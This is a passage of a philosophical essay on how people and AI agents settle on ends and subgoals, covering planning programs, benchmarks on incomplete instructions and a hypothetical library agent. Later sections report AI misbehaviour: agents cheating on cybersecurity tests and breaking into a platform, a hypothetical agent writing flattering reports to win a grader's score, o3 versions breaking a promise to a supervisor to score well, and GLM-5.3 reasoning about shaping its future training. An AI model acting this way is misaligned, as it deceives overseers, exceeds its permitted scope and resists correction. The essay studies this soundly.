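| | What must be in place | Does the new end serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidtz | A drive, such as the wish to survive | Yes, at least when the person chooses the end |
| Frankfurt | Something the person already cares about | Yes, if she adopts the end for a reason; love needs no reason |
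| Reath | An attraction to the new end, and standards for examining it | No |
| Callard | A partial grasp of the new end's value | Only in part |

An instrumentalist can accept most of what Schmidtz says and much of what Frankfurt says. Reath and Callard are more of a threat, because they describe people who adopt an end for reasons that don't all come from ends they already had. The woman who likes the sound of Italian was not already pursuing anything that Italian would serve. Fehige would say that learning Italian fulfils a desire she had. But an attraction is not yet an end, and Reath argues that its strength doesn't settle how much it should count. She might feel a stronger pull towards the casino and still judge that Italian deserves more of her time. The instrumentalist will say that she is consulting her other desires, such as the desire not to lose her savings. This is probably often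 true, but to show that it always is, he would have to explain why she couldn't just think that Italian was more worthwhile.

Callard's case depends on whether Jane really is beginning to grasp something. After three years of concerts, she might decide that music was not worth the trouble. We would naturally say that she had tried to find something out and learned that her first impression was wrong, while an instrumentalist would say that she had tried to acquire a taste and failed. Jane's behaviour fits both descriptions, so the dispute depends on whether anything about music makes it worth loving.

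None of the four accounts lets a person reason her way to a final end from complete indifference. Schmidtz admits that his argument doesn't work for someone who has no desire to live, unless some other desire, such as the desire to escape boredom, can take its place. Frankfurt thinks that if we responded to everything with the same indifference, we would have no reason to care about anything. A better argument for becoming a surgeon will not help a woman so depressed that nothing attracts her. She may need sleep, medicine or company before she can care about anything enough to reason from it.

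## How AI agents arrive at subgoals

A person has to care about something before she can reason her way to an end, and a computer program also needs something to start from. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, programmers stated the goal in exact terms and the program worked out how to reach it. People now give goals in ordinary language to AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Ordinary language is less exact, so the agent has to decide much more for itself.

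### Searching back from a goal

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, a program they hoped could solve any problem that could be stated formally. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If the action isn't possible yet, whatever it requires becomes the next subgoal.

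Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and his car can reduce it. But the car won't work without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so he now needs a repair shop to fit one. Aristotle's man with the coat reasoned in much the same order.

A robot arm that moves toy blocks makes a more exact example. Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of university lectures, defines the arm's actions by what each one requires and what it changes. Three of them are enough here:

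| Action | What it requires | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | The block is on the table with nothing on it, and the arm is empty | The arm holds the block |
| Lift one block off another | The upper block has nothing on it, and the arm is empty | The arm holds the upper block, and the lower one is clear |
| Put a block down | The arm holds the block | The block is on the table, and the arm is empty |

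Suppose block C is on top of block A, A is on the table, and the arm is empty. The goal is for the arm to hold A.

1. The arm isn't holding A. Picking up A would change that, but C is in the way, so clearing A becomes a subgoal.
2. Lifting C off A would clear it. Everything this action requires is already true, so it goes into the plan.
3. The program returns to picking up A. A is now clear, but the arm is holding C, so emptying the arm becomes a subgoal. Putting C on the table achieves it.

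The arm can now pick up A, and the finished plan has three actions: lift C off A, put C down, pick up A. If there were another block on the table, the arm could stack C on it instead. Either place would serve the goal equally well. A person might prefer the tidier one, but a simple program takes whichever action comes first in its list.

The program generated both subgoals, but the search could not change the goal. The program tests for success by checking whether "the arm holds A" is among its facts about the world. If someone had glued C to A, the search would have failed, and the program would not have switched to another block.

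Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists what the General Problem Solver needs before it can start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing situations, the possible actions and their conditions, the differences it can detect, and a table connecting each difference to actions that reduce it. People have to supply all of this. Simon thought that problems in the world hardly ever come in this form, and that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into giving it a structure.

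Simon's example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, but nobody has a definite test for whether a design is right. Other requirements come up as the architect works. When she gets to the heating, she remembers how warm a house should be and looks up how cold the winters get. At any moment she is working on a fairly well-defined problem, but the problem keeps changing. The order matters too, since an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the floor plan.

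Simon argued that a computer could work this way by alternating between a program like the General Problem Solver and a memory that supplies new requirements and subgoals. He may be right that this requires no new kind of process, but in such a system nobody has fixed the whole test for success beforehand. The test depends partly on what the memory contains and on what happens to trigger retrieval.

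### Filling in a partial plan

Someone who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop usually decides later which route to take and which credit card to use. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses this example to explain why plans are partial. The paper turns a theory by the philosopher Michael Bratman into a design for software agents. People have limited time to think and can't foresee how the world will change, so they settle on an end and leave questions about means for later. But the plan must be detailed enough to act on by the time they have to act, so the gaps in it become the next problems to solve.

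Plans also rule out options that conflict with them. A woman who intends to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, but not to pay for it in cash. This saves her from weighing every possible action whenever she makes a decision.

Bratman and colleagues call filling in plans means-end reasoning, which is accurate only in the wide sense of "means". Suppose a woman plans to buy a particular book. Driving to the bookshop is a preliminary step that makes the purchase possible, while paying by card is part of buying the book. If she had planned only to get something good to read on holiday, she would also have to decide what that would be, which is specification.

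Their design includes an opportunity analyser, which proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. These options need not be means to anything the agent already intends. On her way to the bookshop, for example, the woman might notice that a cinema is showing a film she has wanted to see for years. Her intention to see it would be new, but it would serve a desire she already had, so an instrumentalist could accept it.

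The theory influenced a family of programs that represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *Planning Agents* identifies the Procedural Reasoning System, from 1987, as the first one implemented. In his lectures on such programs, Payne uses "deliberation" to mean deciding what state of affairs to achieve, which is almost the opposite of what Aristotle meant by it. The program then uses means-ends reasoning to decide how to achieve that state. Its goal can therefore change while it runs, but programmers write the functions that generate possible goals and choose among them, and the program does not revise those functions.

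Programmers also write the rule for giving up a goal. Payne quotes a story by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque about a household robot that keeps a goal until it achieves the goal or the goal becomes impossible. Its owner asks for his last beer. The robot gets the bottle but deliberately smashes it on the way back. When the manufacturer asks why, the robot replies that it kept its commitment for as long as its specifications required. Its designers had not thought to forbid it from making a goal impossible itself.

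### Goals in ordinary language

Most new AI agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, distinguish the model, which interprets information and proposes actions, from the harness, the surrounding software that assembles this information and manages the use of tools. A typical agent works in a loop:

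1. The harness gives the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes the next action, often together with a plan or a to-do list.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or time runs out.

The plan is part of the text record, so the model can rewrite the plan after any step. In many tasks the model also decides when to stop, with no separate test of whether it has achieved the goal.

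In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". The agent has to book flights, which are a precondition of the holiday, while an afternoon of snorkelling would be part of the holiday itself. The agent also has to decide what counts as a cool experience for this user, and her request doesn't settle whether diving with sharks would be better than a cooking lesson. Like the architect, the agent has to get most of its criteria from elsewhere. It may have some information about the user, and the rest comes from what the model learned in training.

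Other requests leave much less open. If a programmer asks an agent to change some code until a particular test passes, the agent can run the test, much as the blocks program checks its list of facts.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale for the complexity of the goals an agent can handle. A level 1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a level 2 agent pursues one through a more complex sequence of actions. A level 3 agent can break a complex goal into subgoals. A level 4 agent handles many subgoals, some of them hard, and must balance and order them correctly to succeed. A level 5 agent can do all of this, set goals of its own without limit, and work out what a vague objective means.

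Level 5 combines two abilities worth distinguishing, interpreting an underspecified objective and generating goals without limit. The librarian interpreted her objective when she worked out how to serve the town better, but she kept the end the council had given her. An agent that books the shark dive has done something similar, perhaps badly. That doesn't mean it can generate goals without limit, or even manage the long sequences of subgoals at level 4.

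### Leaving out part of the instructions

Several research groups have tested what agents do with incomplete requests by taking clear task instructions and removing some of the information or making it vague.

Huang and colleagues started with 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting the permissions on a directory. They wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The other versions gave these results:

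| Problem with the instructions | Success | Runs in which the agent asked for information or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked for clarification most often when the request contained no goal, but even then they asked in only about a third of runs. In the task about directory permissions, one agent looked at the existing policy and then wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action."

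Nobody answered that question or any other, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed, although asking may have been the most sensible thing it could do. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. Both are far below 76.5%, mainly because agents often didn't ask.

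The researchers also scored every run against the original task, including the parts they had hidden from the agent. In one task, the full instructions are to report the number of lines in a file, but the ambiguous version is only "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." An agent that responded with a good paragraph about the file's contents would fail, though few people would take "summary" to mean a line count. Agents scored low because they rarely did what the researchers had in mind, which doesn't mean they chose badly.

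The zero in the last row also needs careful interpretation. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but in every run they finished, they broke a rule that the researchers had deleted. In the scheduling task, the shortened request told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, yet the researchers counted opening that material as a violation. Agents asked for information or permission in only about one run in twenty, which is more informative than the zero.

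How often an agent asks depends heavily on the harness, so readiness to ask is not a fixed trait of the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with the OpenClaw harness.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks and let agents ask questions of a second language model, which played the user. It knew the original instructions and answered only questions about what was missing. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, but they differed widely in how often they asked. The table gives the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

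| Model | Using software tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Some of the variation comes from differences between the tasks. The missing information was essential in half of the tool tasks but in fewer than a third of the code repairs, where an agent can often learn what a program should do by reading its code.

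On the tool tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 78% when it could ask the user questions. The share rose from 42% to 74% for GPT-5.2 and from 44% to 65% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of the three matched the score it got with complete instructions. On code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% without a user and did no better with one.

Asking also has drawbacks, since it interrupts people, delays the work and can make them trust the agent less. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to ask. An agent can adjust how often it asks if someone mentions these drawbacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, and 266 when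 they told it that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer.

Vague wording can be worse than leaving information out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas an agent may notice if the information is missing altogether. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked about an ambiguous goal less than half as often as about a missing one. "A suitable summary" sounds like a goal, so an agent can start work on it without noticing that it has chosen what kind of summary to write.

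Pu and colleagues also threw out some of their shortened requests. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", the new request makes sense on its own, and an agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It would find all the users and fail by the original standard. The researchers reasonably treated this as a new task rather than an incomplete version of the old one. Distinguishing the two takes judgement, as distinguishing between specifying an end and replacing it can.

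### Whether an agent has ends of its own

Anything a system pursues counts as an end, so an agent that sets out to book a shark dive may well have booking the dive as an end. It has an end *of its own*, in the sense used here, only if it pursues something that isn't for the sake of the task it was given. The experiments on incomplete instructions can't show whether any agent does this.

Every run in these studies begins with a request, so an observer can explain anything the agent does as an attempt to fulfill it. Suppose a user asks for a suitable summary and the agent writes a paragraph of prose. The agent may have thought the user wanted prose, or it may tend to write prose whatever users want. Distinguishing the two would require telling the agent that the user wanted a number and seeing whether it still wrote prose. Huang and colleagues never replied to their agents. Pu and colleagues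 did, and found problems with how agents used the answers in 7% to 15% of the runs that included questions, depending on the model. But an agent that ignores an answer may have lost track of it.

How often an agent asks what the user wants is no better as evidence of whether it has its own agenda. A different harness or a sentence saying that the user is busy can change how often the same model asks, and neither seems likely to change its ends.

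We could ask the agent why it acted, as we could ask Anscombe's man why he was pumping. The agent would probably give a sensible answer, but it produces that answer the same way it produces any other text, and the answer may not describe what led to the action.

Researchers who classify agents mostly avoid the problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their account doesn't require agents to have mental states like ours, since a robot can find its way across a room without humanlike beliefs about it. They also collect seven definitions of an agent from computer science, which differ over whose goals an agent pursues. In a 1997 definition, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in one from 1999, agents act to meet their "design objectives". The blocks program fits the second definition, but nobody would say it had an agenda.

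A better experiment would look for something an agent seems to favour across many unrelated tasks, then test whether the agent still favours it when users ask for the opposite or give it nothing to do. If it did in both cases, that would be some evidence of an end that didn't come from the user. Researchers would still have to decide whether the agent was pursuing anything, or was more like the man in Quinn's example, who turns on any radio he sees without wanting to hear it.

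## Is an AI agent's choice of subgoals mere planning?

In Aristotle's example, a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. Similarly, an AI agent working through a to-do list can seem only to look for ways to reach a goal that someone else has set. If so, its choice of subgoals is mere planning, and the person who set the task has nothing more to decide.

The claim that an AI agent's choice of subgoals is mere planning conflates two questions: what kind of reasoning led to a subgoal, and whose end the subgoal serves. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. An agent that works out what a vague request should mean is doing more than finding means to an end, but it can do this entirely for the person who made the request. An agent can also look only for causal means to an end that none of its users has set.

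### An agent in charge of the library

Suppose the town council gives the librarian's task to an AI agent. The agent can read the library's records, spend its budget and write to its staff, and the council has told it only to make the library serve the town better. Each month a grading program scores the agent's reports. After a week, the agent's plan contains four aims:

- advertise on the buses to bring more people in
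- start a homework club
- serve the town better by giving people a place to study and meet
- get a high score from the grading program, whether or not the library improves

The first three are a causal means, a constituent and a specification, as they were for the human librarian. The high score is none of these, because the agent could get it by writing flattering reports. The agent wants the score whether or not the library improves. If it wanted the score only as a sign that the council was satisfied, it would lose interest on learning that the program was faulty.

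The philosophers discussed so far would probably describe the four aims like this:

| Aim | An Aristotelian | An instrumentalist | Dewey | Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise on the buses | A means, found by deliberation | A means | An end-in-view, to drop if nobody comes | A means |
| Start a homework club | Something "toward the end" | A means in the wide sense | An end-in-view | Part of the end |
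| Give people a place to study and meet | On Wiggins's reading, deliberation about what the end is | A means in the wide sense | An end-in-view, to revise after trying it | A specification, good if it fits the other ends |
| Get a high score | Reasoning from a different end | A different end, which reason cannot fault in itself | One consequence mistaken for the whole | A replacement of the end |

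Nobody disputes that choosing the advertisements is planning, and the disagreement about the homework club is mostly over how widely to use the word "means". The place to study and meet is harder to classify. An instrumentalist can say the agent is estimating what the council wants, but the council may have no definite preference.

On Richardson's account, the agent should choose the specification that best fits its other ends. The human librarian had such ends to consult, but the agent may have none of its own. It might instead consult the council's other ends, as far as it can find them in minutes and budgets. Or its choice might depend on tendencies the model acquired in training, such as recommending study rooms to everybody. In that case, the agent would have specified the council's end according to those tendencies rather than the council's wishes.

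Cammack's reading of Aristotle suggests that the town, not the agent, should decide what its library is for. She thinks a community can decide what a practice is for, while the individual practitioner takes its end as given. But the town has handed the task to the agent without deciding.

Dewey would probably criticise the council for setting an end before anyone had looked into what it would involve. He would expect the agent's discoveries about the town to change what the councillors want, but they can't learn from discoveries that the agent keeps in its working notes.

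### Whether agents can change their objectives

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, takes it as a fact that AI agents cannot change their objectives as autonomously as people can. If that is right, it seems to support the claim that AI agents only plan.

Wang is concerned with choices in which neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. The standard example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options had been equal, this would make joining the better one. If he still has no preference, they were not equal, and philosophers call them incommensurable.

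Wang argues that people can resolve such a choice by reconsidering their ends until they prefer one option. Agents that optimise cannot recognise such a choice. Their designers usually combine several objectives into one weighted score, so one option always scores higher or the two tie exactly. A program can instead list every option that no other option beats on every objective. But this list would include both shelves and tables for the reading room, and it would not show whether they were equal or incommensurable.

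Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each a permissible way to trade one objective against another. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Take the earlier figures, on which shelves would add 5,000 loans a year and tables would add 3,000 visits, and suppose that a visit could reasonably count as either 1.5 or 2 loans:

| Option | Value if a visit is worth 1.5 loans | Value if a visit is worth 2 loans |
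|---|---|---|
| Shelves | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tables | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Shelves with 200 more loans | 5,200 | 5,200 |

The two sets of weights rank shelves and tables differently, and they still do after the small improvement to shelves, so the options are not equal. If tables brought in 4,000 visits, they would rank higher under both sets, at 6,000 and 8,000.

An agent built this way could recognise a hard choice and then ask a person or pick at random. But Wang says that no known technology would let it resolve the choice as the student could, by remaking its own objectives. Some programs do modify their own reward functions, the formulas that score their behaviour. Wang replies that people designed the procedure for these changes to serve their own purposes.

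Wang offers no proof that agents lack this ability and says that the claim relies on expert opinion. Even if the claim is true, it supports the view that agents merely plan less than it seems to. The librarian kept the same end when she settled on tables, and an agent can likewise decide what "serve the town better" will mean this year without being able to remake its objectives. The point about human purposes also concerns whom the agent's objectives serve, and doesn't settle how the agent reasons about them.

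### Imposed ends and unstated goals

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak has its characteristic ends by nature, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie thinks AI systems also get their ends from outside, through design, training and use.

Aristotle called a thing hypothetically necessary if a given end requires it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Fourie uses this idea to explain why an AI system might try to acquire resources although nobody told it to. A system with a long-term goal may need more resources if they are scarce where it works. Other goals may arise by accident, when a user's request interacts with a quirk of training that nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for example by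 having systems plan over shorter periods, rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs.

This explains the advertisements better than it explains the tables. If people must visit the library for it to help them, the agent has to get them there somehow. But the goal "serve the town better" doesn't require tables, since a library full of novels might serve the town too. Fourie notes that Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity is not a claim about deliberation, so the theory allows a separate account of how an agent chooses among specifications.

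Fourie also points out that people impose ends on an AI system at several levels, and these ends can conflict. The developer's training may have given the library agent the aim of scoring well, while the council gave it the aim of improving the library. So even if all of an agent's ends come from outside, its subgoals may not serve whoever it works for.

A subgoal can also be purely a means and still do serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the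 task's goal, so cheating in this sense is always a choice of means. Showing that an agent was only planning therefore does not show that its plan was harmless.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and a goal as a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone desires. Specifying a vague goal such as "Serve the town better" means deciding which states will count, whereas "Lend 5,000 more books this year" already makes that fairly clear.

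Chin and colleagues allow goals to be vague or even unstated. Mathematicians never met to adopt the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but an observer can infer it from what they do. Inferring goals this way is sensible for mathematics but risky for the library, because if we inferred the council's goal from what its agent did, the agent could never get the goal wrong.

Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company to show how someone can set goals while serving someone else's. The company decides the route and the schedule. The driver sets his own goals about how to drive the route and deliver each parcel, and the company needs these to fit with its own. The truck's brakes also have a job to do, but the driver didn't set it. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI system as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. By that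 standard the library agent may resemble the driver more than the brakes, though the council gave it hardly any directions, while the driver had a set route.

### Testing what an agent is after

The council can see that its agent is advertising on the buses, but the advertisements might serve several aims. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

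Suppose the extra visitors are worth 5 to the agent and advertising costs 1. Advertising is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the visitors were guaranteed to come without advertisements, doing nothing would be worth 5, which is at least as good as 4, so the agent advertises in order to bring in visitors. The advertisements also earn money for the bus company, but if only that money were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so the company's income is a side effect.

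The full definition covers actions done for several reasons. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good. That set includes the three benefits but not the mailing list.

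Nobody can look up how much an AI agent values visitors, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies on behaviour. A researcher guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answers as the original definition if the agent always chooses the best action for its goals, however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

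They apply the test to an earlier experiment with a video game. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin did not fully explain why it ran there. When the training levels had coins in many places, the agent learned to go for the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a now-outdated language model. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, and once the user had said "monkey", it hinted at bananas.

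By this test, GPT-4 intended both "monkey" and "banana", though it intended "monkey" only as a means to "banana". The test separates intended outcomes from side effects, but it does not separate means from final ends. To separate those, a researcher can also ask whether the agent would still pursue an outcome if what it leads to were already guaranteed. If GPT-4 stops hinting at monkeys once the user is guaranteed to say "banana", that is evidence that "monkey" was only a means.

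The same method could help test whether the library agent wanted a high score. The council could promise it the top score whatever its reports contained. If the agent then stopped flattering itself, the score was part of what it wanted. To show that the agent wanted the score for its own sake, the council would also have to rule out as a motive everything a good score might lead to, such as another contract or protection from retraining.

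Specifications are harder to identify with this test. If the church across the road opens a study room, the agent may cancel the tables. This would suggest that it intended people to have somewhere to study, but it wouldn't show whether the agent thought a study room would lead to a better-served town or was what serving the town consisted of. To find that out, the council would have to look at how the agent planned to judge its own success.

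Changing a prompt can also change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

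### When models side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real models pursue anything like the library agent's high score. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that serves the developers and one that seeks the grader's approval behave alike.

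To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, so that the models could not imitate AI systems in the text. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

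Setting the two parties against each other was important because, in earlier trials where the documents described one party at a time, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

In one of the tests, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to complete its coding task. The researchers compared early and late versions from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, with about 300 runs in each condition. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

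| Version | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often when the leadership wanted the assigned task finished, which is hard to explain as mere planning. Breaking the promise looks like a means to the task, but the task was the same in both conditions, so if the late version had broken its promise only to get the coding done, it should have done so about equally often in each. If it had been following the leadership's wishes, it should have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished.

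The result is also evidence against the behaviour being a blind habit, like that of Quinn's man who turns on radios. A habit of breaking promises would not have almost disappeared when the model came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version seems to have behaved in whatever way it thought would score well.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training when averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was small or uncertain in some sets. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, showed much less change. The researchers considered other explanations, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, and judged that none accounted for the results.

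They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this partly to the original model's leaning and partly to weak training.

So at least one model has made choices that did not serve what its users or developers wanted. But it may not have sought the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish a model that does so from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, some of that reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers could not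 easily tell whether the model thought it was in training.

### Reasoning about its own future goals

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model sometimes reasons about what training will do to it. They noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3. The model would reason that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations and took this into account in deciding what to do.

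The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models. They call the pattern occasional. Their best guess, as Højmark and Newman explain, is that it developed from reward-seeking and from reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning.

A system that only looks for means to an assigned task would have little reason to consider what it will want afterwards. Frankfurt thought that caring about something includes wanting to go on caring about it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to protect his desire to live. If GLM-5.3's written reasoning describes what led to its actions, the model was doing something similar.

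Still, preserving a goal is different from adopting one. An instrumentalist can say that keeping a goal is a means to achieving it, since a future model that lacks the goal is unlikely to pursue it. Nothing in the examples suggests that GLM-5.3 adopted a new final end through reasoning. But they do give some reason to doubt Wang's claim about objectives. If a model's behaviour in training affects what later versions pursue, a model that knows this has an indirect way to influence their objectives. Wang could reply that people still design the training, and the transcripts don't show that GLM-5.3 succeeded in influencing it.

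GLM-5.3 appears to have thought it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training ended.

### Whether a system needs ends of its own

Some people will object that none of this can be deliberation about ends, because a system with no ends of its own has nothing to deliberate about. Similarly, Wang argues that a language model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona plays the part of a person deciding, by predicting what text should come next. It does not want seafood, good weather or a cheaper holiday for itself.

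But people can reason about ends they don't share. An architect can work out what a good home would be for a family with three children and a grandmother without wanting to live there herself. She does need some end of her own to start, as the objector may reply, such as doing good work or earning a living. An agent that keeps changing its plan until the library has its tables also has an end in the sense used here, because it is pursuing something, even if it feels nothing about libraries.

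A stricter objection is that the agent doesn't really pursue anything, and only produces text that resembles the work of someone who does. Even if that were true, the town would still get a reading room full of tables. Nor would it show that the agent is merely planning, because planning means reasoning from a goal to the steps that would achieve it, and an agent that pursues nothing has no goal to reason from.

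The objection is more persuasive when applied to the agent's reasons, because the agent's explanation for choosing tables may not describe what led to the choice. If the agent writes that teenagers have nowhere to do their homework, the council can still check whether this is true and whether tables would help them. The council can use these checks to judge whether the specification is good, but it will not learn from them what the agent would do in another town.

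### Who decides what the council asked for

The council can judge the agent's choice between two bus companies by its results. But when the agent decides that a better library is a place to study and meet, it also decides what counts as a good result. A year later it may truthfully report that visits are up by 3,000 and that it has done what the council asked. A councillor who wanted more children to read novels would have reason to complain, even if the agent's planning was excellent from the tables onwards.

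As the principal, the council has the authority to decide what its request means, but it can use that authority only if it knows the request was unclear. In the experiments with incomplete instructions, agents often went ahead without asking, so the council should not take an agent's silence as a sign that the request was clear.

Better instructions help avoid the problem, but agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has never relied on instructions to cover everything. An agent's authority generally extends beyond the principal's explicit instructions to whatever is reasonably needed to carry them out, given what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Without this rule, a buyer sent to another city would have to call the principal about every unforeseen detail.

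More words also leave more to interpret. If the council writes that the reading room is for people to study and meet, someone still has to decide whether a company may hold paid tutoring sessions there every afternoon.

The council therefore has to choose which decisions to keep. As Wang points out, referring every hard choice to a person would be dangerous in a self-driving car and tiresome in a library. It makes more sense where choices are infrequent and there is time to think, as with refitting the reading room. The council can leave the colour of the chairs to the agent.

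For larger choices, the agent should present its specification of the goal separately from its plan. If it reports only "I have ordered forty tables", the council may discuss only the price. If it also says "I have taken a better library to mean one where people can study and meet, and this will leave less room for books", the councillors can say whether that is what they want. They may not know until they see the choice described this way, and a trial with six tables could help them decide.

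Agency law also lets a principal approve an agent's unauthorized act afterwards, though the approval normally binds the principal only if it knew the important facts. A council that signs the invoice for the tables without hearing about the specification has approved the purchase but not the specification. If the agent decides six months later that a place to study need not open on Saturdays, it should bring that decision back to the council too.
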